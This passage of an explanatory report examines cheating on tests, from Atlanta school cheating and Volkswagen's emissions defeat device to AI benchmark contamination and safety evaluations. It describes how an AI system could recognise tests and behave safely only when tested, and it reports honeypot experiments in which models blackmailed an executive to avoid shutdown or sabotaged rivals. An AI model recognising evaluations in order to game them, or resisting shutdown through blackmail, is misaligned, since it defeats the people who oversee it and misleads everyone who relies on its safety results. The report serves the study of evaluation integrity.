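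The previous section gave a scheme known to thirty people a 45% chance of exposure. That estimate was based on the assumption that one person talking is enough. In Atlanta, many people talked, but to managers who had reasons to suppress their complaints.

### The trial

The special investigators could not convict anyone, so they passed their evidence to the authorities. Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) reported that three district attorneys would decide whether to prosecute. Twelve people went on trial. According to Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Atlanta Public Schools Cheating Scandal*, the trial lasted six months and ended in 2015 with 11 convictions, on charges that included racketeering, a crime usually associated with organized gangs.

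Prosecutors had also charged Hall in 2013, but she had cancer and died during the trial, so no court decided whether she was guilty. The Blaze's *Culture of Corruption Report Finds Widespread Teacher Cheating Intimidation in Atlanta Schools* (2011) quotes her lawyer denying that she knew or should have known of any widespread cheating. The investigators concluded that she "either knew or should have known" and that she had falsely certified to the state that her schools followed the testing rules. They did not find that she ordered anyone to change answers.

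"Should have known" covers negligence as well as wilful blindness. Hall's demand for direct proof is consistent with wilful blindness, but also with a distant manager sincerely believing in her programme. Either way, Atlanta was a case of organizational cheating, because school principals led much of it.

### Chicago and New York

Few districts have been investigated as Atlanta was, so its findings are weak evidence of how common such cheating is. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt estimated the rate for Chicago elementary schools from 1993 to 2000 data. They had no answer sheets to check for erasures, but they had each pupil's answer to every question, and they looked for two signs of cheating. One was a jump in a class's scores one year, followed by a very small rise or a fall the next. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils in a weak class giving the same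 correct answers to a run of hard questions.

In honest classes, these two signs are mostly unrelated. But among the classes with the strangest answers, far more than expected also had the jump and fall in scores. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, which they estimated occurred in 4–5% of classes a year.

They could then check their method. In spring 2002 the Chicago schools retested more than 100 classes a few weeks after the ordinary exam, under conditions that kept teachers from cheating. The table gives reading gains since the previous year, in points on the test's scale.

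| Classes | Gain on the ordinary exam | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspected of cheating to hide poor teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classes suspected of cheating lost more than half their gains, while the classes that seemed only to have good teachers kept theirs. The 4–5% estimate is probably too low. When Jacob and Levitt altered real data to imitate a teacher who corrects six answers for half the class, their method detected fewer than 60% of the cases. It detected 4% when the simulated teacher corrected three answers for a quarter of the class.

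Cheating in Chicago also increased with the stakes. In 1996 the city began putting schools with low reading scores on probation, and soon afterwards began holding back pupils who failed. Each policy raised the rate of suspected cheating in low-scoring classes by roughly half a percentage point per test, from an average of 1.1%. High-scoring classes, which neither policy was likely to affect, showed no significant change.

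Much milder cheating can be far more widespread. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied New York's Regents exams, which pupils have to pass to graduate from high school. Teachers marked papers from their own school, including essays that left room for judgement. The main pass mark was 65 out of 100, and 55 was enough for a lesser diploma.

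Without manipulation, the number of pupils at each score should rise and fall smoothly. Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and used it to predict how many pupils should have scored close to them. Fewer pupils than predicted scored just below the pass marks, and more scored at or just above them. Using 1.63 million exams taken between 2004 and 2010, the researchers estimated that teachers had inflated about 6% of all scores, and about 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short of a pass mark.

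During those years the rules required schools to re-mark maths and science papers that scored 60 to 64. When the state told schools in 2011 to stop re-marking near misses, manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

The New York teachers do not seem to have acted mainly out of fear for their jobs. Dee and colleagues found that school ratings and performance pay could not explain the pattern, and suggested that teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. The extra points raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10, perhaps because pupils who narrowly passed never had to learn the basics properly.

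The three rates count different things (schools, classes and exam papers), so they can't be ranked. But they suggest that wholesale alteration of records is much rarer than generous marking near a pass mark.

### What altering records would take at an AI developer

In Atlanta the answer sheets were the main record of the test, and people who needed higher scores had the sheets in their own building. An AI developer's tests usually leave more records. The testing software can save every answer, along with its grade, the time and the version of the model. To hide the 12 altered grades in the nerve-agent example, the manager would also have to replace the saved answers and any copies and summaries that other teams already had.

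Several teams could also notice. Someone who saw a count of 30 during testing might well ask why the system card says 18. Still, the investigators implicated 13 people at Parks, where the cheating went on for years. Whether AI staff would speak up depends partly on how well the law protects whistleblowers and whether they can complain to someone outside the company.

A developer could fabricate a result more simply by leaving the logs alone and publishing a false number. Readers of a system card cannot see the logs, so only insiders who know the real count could recognize that the number is false.

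Outsiders could catch either kind of fake by repeating the test, as Chicago did. Retesting should work even better on AI models than on children, because children learn and forget between exams while a saved model stays the same. A true count of 30 might come back as 27 or 33 but would rarely fall to 18. However, the outsiders would need the exact version the company tested, which may be an internal one without safeguards. New York's method would be less useful because a developer publishes only a handful of scores for each model, while Dee and colleagues had more than a million.

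The New York case may nevertheless be the closer parallel, because many safety tests also rely on judgement. Suppose the limit is 20 harmful answers, and a safety team rechecks them whenever the count is 21 but never when it is 19. Even if every correction is honest, rechecking only the failures will tend to produce more passes. The team could avoid this by rechecking every result the same way, or by having people with no stake in the launch do the grading.

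None of the AI incidents described so far, such as OpenAI's HealthBench error or the models' cheating in AISI's tests, involved staff altering safety results. Documenting fabrication would require the original records and probably insiders willing to testify. Georgia did not document the cheating in Atlanta's schools until 2011, ten years after a newspaper first questioned their scores, and doing so required the state's ability to scan every answer sheet and issue subpoenas.

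## Building a product to pass its test: Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests for years without anyone having to alter the results. The laboratories measured the cars correctly, and the cars did run cleanly on the test equipment. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and asthma. The cars contained a defeat device, a part or program that weakens a product's controls in normal use but leaves them on during the official test.

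Much of what outsiders know about the fraud comes from Volkswagen's admissions. The company pleaded guilty in 2017, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* includes a statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as true. The statement identifies the managers involved only by letter. They ranked below the company's management board, so the statement does not establish what the board knew.

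### An engine that could not pass honestly

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a 2.0-litre diesel engine for the United States, where it badly wanted to sell more diesel cars. The US had begun phasing in much stricter limits on NOx in 2004, and they took full effect with model year 2007. The limit for these cars was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

Diesel engines can meet such a limit, but the methods have drawbacks. Some Volkswagens had a trap in the exhaust that stored NOx until the engine briefly burned extra fuel to clear it, so cleaner exhaust meant worse fuel economy. Others sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust to break down the NOx. Using more of this fluid requires more frequent refills or a bigger tank. Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi designed a 3.0-litre engine with the urea system and saved fluid on the road, partly because a bigger tank would have made the trunk smaller.

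The managers in charge of the 2.0-litre engine realized that they could not build one that met the limit and also attracted enough buyers. The developer in the delay calculation could fix its model in 30 days, but Volkswagen's managers thought they would lose the product if they were honest.

They turned to software that Audi had already developed. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning that its purpose was to defeat the test, and that in this form it could "absolutely not be used" in the American project. A supervisor authorized it anyway. That autumn, more engineers objected, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to the head of engine development. At a November meeting, the head decided to keep the defeat device and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

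Technical problems divided the team through 2007. By October the new limits were fully in force, and the company still had no engine that could actually meet them. After a contentious meeting, the next head of engine development let the project go ahead, knowing the cars would pass only with the software. Employees then described the emissions system to regulators in detail but left out the defeat device, and the company advertised the cars as "clean diesel".

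### How the defeat device worked

In the official US test, a car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main schedule takes about 31 minutes, covers 17.8 kilometres and never exceeds 91 kilometres an hour. The schedule is the same every time, so a programmer can describe it exactly.

Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) violation notice, which lists four of the software's inputs.

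| Input | How it helps to identify a test |
|---|---|
| Steering wheel position | A car on rollers goes straight, so nobody turns the wheel |
| Speed | The driver follows the published schedule |
| Engine running time | It gives the point in the schedule that the car should have reached |
| Air pressure | It falls with altitude, so a low reading points to a mountain road |

Suppose, with simplified numbers, that the schedule takes a car 3 kilometres in the first five minutes and 6 kilometres in the first ten. A car that has covered 2.9 kilometres after five minutes and 6.1 after ten, without its steering wheel turning, is almost certainly in a laboratory. A commuter might match one of those distances by chance but would have to turn at some point. When the inputs matched the test, the software kept the engine in "dyno mode", with full emissions controls. Otherwise it used "street mode", which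 made the controls much less effective.

If the software did not detect a test, the car would fail it, but if the software misclassified ordinary driving as a test, the car would run for long periods in a mode that Volkswagen had not built it to sustain. In 2012, engineers suspected that this second error was causing hardware failures in customers' cars. They explained their suspicion to two senior managers using a document showing how the software worked, and both managers told them to destroy the document.

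The engineers then changed the software so that cars started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when it detected a test. They added the steering check to make detection more reliable. A senior manager approved the check in April 2013, after some employees had again raised concerns. Volkswagen installed it in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update would improve the cars.

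The 3.0-litre engines varied the dose of urea. The EPA alleged, in a statement reproduced by ScienceBlog, that these cars began leaving their clean mode exactly one second after the initial phases of the test ended. They emitted up to nine times the limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Software that relaxes emissions controls can be legal. Scientific American explains that most cars have some, for example to give the engine more power on a steep hill. But the manufacturer has to tell regulators about it and justify it, for instance by showing that it protects the engine from damage. Volkswagen hid its program because it could not have justified software whose purpose was to recognize the test.

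### Road tests in California

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. It suspected that Europe's tests were weaker than America's, and hired a team at West Virginia University to measure American versions of European cars. According to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, the university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

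Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured emissions from a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They rented the Jetta and the X5 and got the Passat from a private owner. They put a portable gas analyser in each car and drove it over set routes in California, usually twice. The table gives average NOx emissions as a multiple of the 0.043-gram limit.

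| Route | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway near Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Central Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| Central San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| Central San Francisco | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |
| Official test schedule in the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |

The team could rule out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and all had low mileage. The engines were warm before each road test, which should have reduced emissions, since the official schedule includes a cold start. The team also checked its portable analyser against California's laboratory equipment. The clearest comparison comes from the route through central Los Angeles, which follows nearly the same streets that regulators used to develop the official schedule. The Jetta emitted 23 times the limit on that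 route, but only half the limit on the rollers.

The Passat also went nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady speed.

None of this proved that Volkswagen had cheated, and Thompson and colleagues did not claim that it had. They suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be using less urea so that it needed refilling less often. The BMW also emitted almost ten times the limit on the mountain road, where the engine had to work hard. A gap between laboratory and road emissions shows that the official number is a poor guide to normal driving, but it does not show whether anyone intended the gap.

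### False explanations and the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the road results around March 2014. Engineers formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions, and senior managers decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. In April the task force briefed a manager on the fines the company could face if regulators found the device.

The California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator, worked with the EPA to find the cause, running more tests and asking increasingly specific questions. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. Over the following months, the company offered repairs that did not address the real cause. In March 2015, Audi employees told California that the 3.0-litre engines did not have the same problem, and the state approved those cars the next day.

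Regulators finally forced Volkswagen to admit the cheating by threatening not to certify its 2016 models, which would have kept them off the market. In August 2015, senior managers approved a script that would continue the concealment at a meeting with the California regulator. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed and said that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. On 3 September, the company admitted that the 2.0-litre cars had a defeat device. The EPA made its charges public in a notice on 18 September. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced both the notice and the state's own investigation.

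Even then, Volkswagen denied for another two months that the 3.0-litre engines had illegal software. Inside the company, a lawyer's remarks about an upcoming order to preserve documents led about 40 employees to delete thousands of files, many of which the company later recovered.

Dozens of employees therefore seem to have known about the software by the end, and some had known since 2006. Yet the U.S. Department of Justice does not describe any employee telling US regulators about it before August 2015. As in Atlanta, employees who objected went to their managers, and mostly kept working after the managers overruled them.

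### Fines and convictions

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and to accept three years of probation and an independent monitor. It had already agreed to a $15 billion civil settlement with environmental authorities and car owners, according to Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017). These sums total $19.3 billion, or about $33,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars involved in the United States.

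The criminal fine could have been much larger. Prosecutors calculated a range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion under the federal sentencing guidelines. They took about 20% off the bottom of that range because Volkswagen had cooperated, then subtracted $11 billion for what it was already paying to car owners and for environmental repair.

By March 2017, US prosecutors had charged seven employees. One of them, James Liang, who had worked in diesel development since before the project began, pleaded guilty. Volkswagen dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three others.

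An earlier scandal should have warned Volkswagen. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines paid more than a billion dollars to settle charges that they too had used software to cheat on emissions tests. Drew Kodjak, who ran the ICCT, told Scientific American that the penalties were severe but that without random testing a company "might not get caught". Volkswagen sold its cars for about seven years before it had to admit cheating.

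### Legal gaming in Europe

Carmakers can also exploit a test without installing a hidden program. European fuel consumption ratings came from a fixed laboratory test, and a manufacturer could lower them within the rules, for example by submitting a carefully prepared car. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on these ratings. Then the European Union began to limit carbon emissions from new cars, and several countries based car taxes on the ratings.

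*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) compared official ratings with the fuel that drivers actually used. According to the Cato Institute's summary, published under the same title, the gap was large and rising in cars built after the policies began. By model year 2014 it averaged more than 50%, so a car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres would typically use more than 6. About 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policies began was false, so if the average rating fell by 1 litre, real consumption fell by only about a third of a litre.

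The timing is good evidence that the policies caused much of the gap, because the test had existed long before it affected taxes and carbon limits. But fuel records cannot show how each manufacturer lowered its ratings or whether every method was legal.

Reynaert and Sallee also found that car buyers probably gained overall from gaming. It misled them about fuel costs, but manufacturers saved money and passed on enough of it through lower prices to outweigh that harm. Gaming also caused climate damage, which the researchers put at $1.2 billion a year. At their value of $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, that is 30 million tons a year that the ratings had wrongly counted as saved. Customers of an AI developer could similarly gain from an inflated safety score if it brought them a cheaper or earlier model while other people bore most of the risk.

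The gap grew much less in the United States. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) attributes this to the penalties that US authorities impose on manufacturers for misstating fuel economy, and notes that the European Union had no central authority to fine carmakers or order recalls. The comparison supports the case for penalties, although the two markets also differ in their tests and cars.

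Some conduct falls in a disputed area between Volkswagen's fraud and legal gaming. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments measured the NOx emissions of almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and emissions averaged more than six times the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Most of these manufacturers did not hide what their software did. They argued that it was legal because European rules let a car relax its emission controls in some conditions. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesels and classed emissions as suspicious in at least 77% of results, a sign that a prohibited device was likely. That judgement is based on emissions data and does not rule out the manufacturers' legal defence.

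In 2017 Europe added a road test to its requirements for new cars. Regulators now measure NOx with portable equipment, much as the West Virginia team did. Because traffic makes each drive slightly different, software can no longer rely on matching a fixed schedule of speeds. However, the road test does not limit fuel use, so it does little to close the gap that Reynaert and Sallee measured.

### A predictable test and a car anyone could rent

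*How They Did It*, a study of the software in these cars by Contag, Li and colleagues, traces the opportunity for cheating to two features of emissions testing. The tests are standardized, and they measure what leaves the tailpipe without examining the car's software. Standardization is fair to competing manufacturers and lets laboratories compare results, but it also means that an engineer who wants to cheat can know exactly what the software must recognize.

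Small changes to a test can make it much harder to anticipate. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes an experiment in which a driver followed Europe's official speed schedule with deviations of less than 14 kilometres an hour. NOx emissions rose from about 180 milligrams per kilometre on the normal schedule to 584. Another variation, with deviations of less than 15 kilometres an hour, raised them by only 24 milligrams per kilometre, so a regulator would need to try several variations and keep them secret.

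Volkswagen could hide its program from the regulators but could not control the cars after selling them. Anyone could rent one, drive it anywhere, measure the same gases as the official laboratory and compare the results with a legal limit. According to *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022), a team led by the computer scientist Kirill Levchenko also found copies of the cars' software on Volkswagen's maintenance website and on forums for car enthusiasts.

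An AI developer could build a defeat device more easily than Volkswagen did. In the nerve-agent example, the filter that switches on for requests in the test's format does the same job as the steering check. Some models can recognize tests without a filter. Outsiders could expose the filter by buying access to the model and rewording the same requests, as the West Virginia team tested the cars on the road instead of on rollers.

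Most customers use the leading AI models over the internet, while the models stay on the developers' computers. A developer can see which account is sending requests, and could give a known tester safer answers or change the model before anyone repeats the test. Volkswagen had no such control over a Jetta that testers had rented. Models that anyone can download and run are more like cars in this respect, because a tester can keep a copy and test it without the developer knowing.

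## Benchmark contamination in AI

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain test questions, answers or close copies of them. Models learn from huge collections of text that may include the test, so a developer can gain an advantage similar to Volkswagen's without taking any deliberate step, whereas Volkswagen had to write software that recognized its test. Most evidence of contamination comes from benchmarks of ability in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

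### How test material gets into training

Benchmark questions most easily enter a model's training data through copies on the web. Researchers publish a benchmark, people discuss the questions on forums, and a developer's software collects both with other web pages, even if nobody intends it to. Even a secret test may give little protection if its creators built it from public material. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test based on published case reports, which a model may pass by remembering the reports.

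Paraphrased and translated test questions also give away the answers, and filters for exact copies miss them. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which a fairly small model trained on rephrased test questions scored about as well as the much larger GPT-4.

Contamination can also happen by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how paraphrased questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, got into the training data of a model called Soofi S. The developers tracked its scores during training and saw nothing odd, because the paraphrases raised the GPQA score slowly, as real learning would. They learned of the problem only when outsiders inspected the data. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders could not catch the same mistake in it.

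Developers can also buy or generate data that resembles a test. Wu, Hong and colleagues note in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) that the pursuit of higher scores has created a supply of datasets built for this purpose. Using one is deliberate but not necessarily cheating, since math practice problems can teach math. But the model may learn the style of the test better than the subject. Angulo and colleagues cite 2024 work by Mirzadeh and colleagues on models that did well on new word problems but often failed when someone changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause.

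Finally, a developer can repeatedly tune a model against the same score without training on the questions. Suppose engineers try 20 changes, none of which really improves the model. Each helps on some test questions and hurts on others by luck, so the score moves up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the engineers keep the change with the best score, the score will rise by 5 or 6 points on average. The gain would vanish on new questions, though the engineers may sincerely believe they have made progress.

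A held-out test, which the developer keeps out of training and development, prevents direct copying and repeated tuning. A model can still learn the source material or the style of the questions, or find answers during the test, as some models did in AISI's hacking tests.

### How researchers look for contamination

Someone with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. A typical program breaks each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and flags any run that also appears in the training data. This method finds copies but misses most paraphrases and translations.

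Test writers can help by putting a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then discard any document containing the code from their training data. If a model can complete the code from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on a document containing it. But the code doesn't help when someone copies a question to a forum without it.

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes another sign of contamination, which Oren and colleagues found in 2024. A model that has trained on a published test file tends to assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled order. For a clean model, the chance that the published order would score higher than 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100. The method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which many developers do not reveal.

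Outsiders who can see only a model's answers have to look for contamination by comparing scores, for example on a public test and a new test written to match it. In 2024 Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems that matched a popular public test, GSM8K, in style and difficulty. According to Opoku and Banahene, accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems for some families of models and hardly at all for others. Many of the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

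Another way to check for contamination is to publish only part of a test and see whether models do better on that part. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) wrote 820 problems, released 615 and kept 205 private. They compared scores on the two parts for 47 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.97, and the median difference was about 4% of the range from the weakest configuration to the strongest.

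This shows that the two parts are similarly difficult, so a gap that appears after the release will be easier to interpret. It does not show that public tests are free of contamination, because Patel and colleagues ran the models before releasing any of the problems. A high correlation would also not be enough by itself, because it would stay the same if every model gained 10 points on the public problems.

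### Why a gap proves little

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 public questions correctly (80%) and 144 of 200 new ones (72%). The 8-point gap could be luck. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. With 2,000 questions in each set, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and luck would no longer plausibly explain the gap.

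But the new questions might also be harder, and adding more of them wouldn't correct for the difference. Researchers can check by testing a model that has seen neither set. If it scores 60% on the public questions and 55% on the new ones, about 5 of the 8 points probably come from difficulty. Opoku and Banahene cite an extreme case from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals.

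Clean models are often unavailable, so CleanScore relies on questions that no model can have seen. Opoku and Banahene took 200 GSM8K problems and used a language model to write two new versions of each, with different names and sentences but the same numbers and answer. They also composed 60 private problems and rewrote them the same way, to measure how much rewriting alone changes a score. If a model scores 6 points higher on the original GSM8K problems than on their rewrites, and 1 point higher on the original private problems than on theirs, the estimated advantage from exposure is 5 points. They allow a margin of 2 points in case rewriting affects the two sets differently, and add the sampling error.

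An audit of five small open models checked each for contamination on GSM8K and a science test called ARC-Challenge. None of the ten results met the audit's standard for contamination. But the standard is so strict that, in simulations, it detected a real 10-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits.

Opoku and Banahene contaminated four small models to see what such an audit misses. They trained each on 100 GSM8K problems and left out another 100 for comparison. The table shows how many more points the models gained on the leaked problems than on the others, averaged over four training runs.

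| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on rewrites the model never saw | Gap visible to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

About three quarters of the gain from a leak carried over to the rewrites, although the estimate ranges from half to all of it. A leak worth 25 points would therefore look like one worth about 6 in an audit that compares scores on the original questions and the rewrites. In an experiment on ARC, where the rewrites left the answer options unchanged, a leak raised accuracy by 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the rewrites, so the audit would not have detected it.

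These results come from small models and concentrated leaks, so they may not apply to leading models. But any model that has memorized an answer can still use it when only the wording changes, so a reworded test can miss contamination. A twin test such as GSM1k also changes the numbers in the questions, and should catch more of this memorization.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a programming test with 500 problems, each from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The original fixes are public, and many AI developers train their models on code from these projects.

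OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by filtering an older test, and the industry adopted it widely. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. OpenAI had first noticed the contamination in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the bug report didn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

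OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked whether it had revealed them in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when GPT-5 gave it only the problem's ID.

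The audit also found flaws that lower scores. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole test. Most of these flaws were hidden tests that reject correct fixes.

OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that removing contaminated problems lowers the success rates of the top ten entries by up to 11.8%. On a related test, Multi-SWE-bench, the drop is up to 55.9%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that BenchChecker's method depends on assumptions about when each model's training data ends and how to interpret the model's answers.

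Some of the other evidence is a score gap that may have causes besides contamination. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites Liang and colleagues' finding that models could recall file locations up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, but only up to 53% for problems from elsewhere. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that the SWE-bench Verified problems were selected for being well described, which might make the right file easier to identify. Its own audit found that contamination was widely possible but confirmed fewer incidents.

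OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found rarer and milder contamination. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of the benchmark's problems were broken.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, which scored just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025).

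On the same day, Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. In January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many people who worked on the problems had not known about this support. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but 50. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them never heard this.

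Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in a reply to the post and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Other commenters objected that the company could still test experimental models on them and keep whatever changes raised the score. OpenAI's Nat McAleese denied this as well, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

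Besiroglu also pointed to a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which would let Epoch AI check the company's results. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the organization was still developing the set. Glazer believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

OpenAI later reported a score of 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, but Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers innocent explanations for the gap: OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it tested on a different selection of problems.

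The 48 private problems in the hardest group allow a fairer comparison, because OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 over two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. The model thus solved 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of the others. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, although eight is a small number. Even so, Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* acknowledges that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence" in the company's FrontierMath results. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* notes that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

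### Intent, and what carries over to safety tests

None of these cases proves that a developer contaminated a model on purpose. Models from three competing companies had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, but all three companies had reason to train on public code, so the contamination was most likely accidental. OpenAI published this evidence against its own model, though by then progress on the test had slowed and the company had less to lose by abandoning it. In the FrontierMath case, Epoch AI admitted poor disclosure, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. Wu and colleagues mention reports accusing some developers of deliberate contamination, and Meta denied such an allegation about its Llama 4 models.

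The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because deliberate contamination can look just like an accident. A developer that wanted a higher score could choose not to filter the test out of its training data.

On dangerous-capability tests, where a low score looks safe, leaked answers raise the score and make a model look more dangerous. Broken questions that reject correct answers make it look less capable, and therefore safer. OpenAI uses capability tests in safety decisions under its *Preparedness Framework*. Contamination makes a model look safer when the training data pair the test's harmful requests with refusals, as in the nerve-agent example.

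Many safety tests are private, so developers are less likely to copy them from the web into training data by accident. But the developer often holds the answers and can run the tests as many times as it likes. OpenAI had similar access to FrontierMath, though Epoch AI also had the problems and could run its own tests.

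## Training AI models against their own safety evaluations

Training a model on a safety test is harder to judge than contamination of a maths test, where memorizing the answers has no benefit. A developer that finds its model helping people make nerve agents is supposed to train it to stop, and the obvious training material is the set of requests that exposed the fault. Training on those requests can fix the fault, make the test results unreliable, or do some of both.

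In the nerve-agent example, training on the test's 200 requests cut the number of harmful answers from 30 to zero. That result alone does not show whether the model would also refuse harmful requests it was not trained on. Staff could check by writing 200 new ones. If the model helps with 4 of them, the training mostly worked. If it helps with 28, the underlying problem remains, and the original test can no longer detect it.

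### Anthropic's experiment with test-like training

The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's study of its own practice. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to stop its models from committing blackmail. In a 2025 test, Anthropic had models act as an assistant at a fictional firm. The model learned that the firm planned to shut it down and that it could blackmail an executive to prevent this. Models from several developers often did so. Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model could sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for crimes. Researchers call such tests honeypots because each offers the model a tempting way to misbehave.

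Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers began by training against the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios very similar to the honeypots, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved correctly, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%.

They then kept the type of scenario and improved the responses. While generating the examples, they gave the model extra instructions, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and they removed these instructions before training. The model resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but it explained why more often in the new set. Training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

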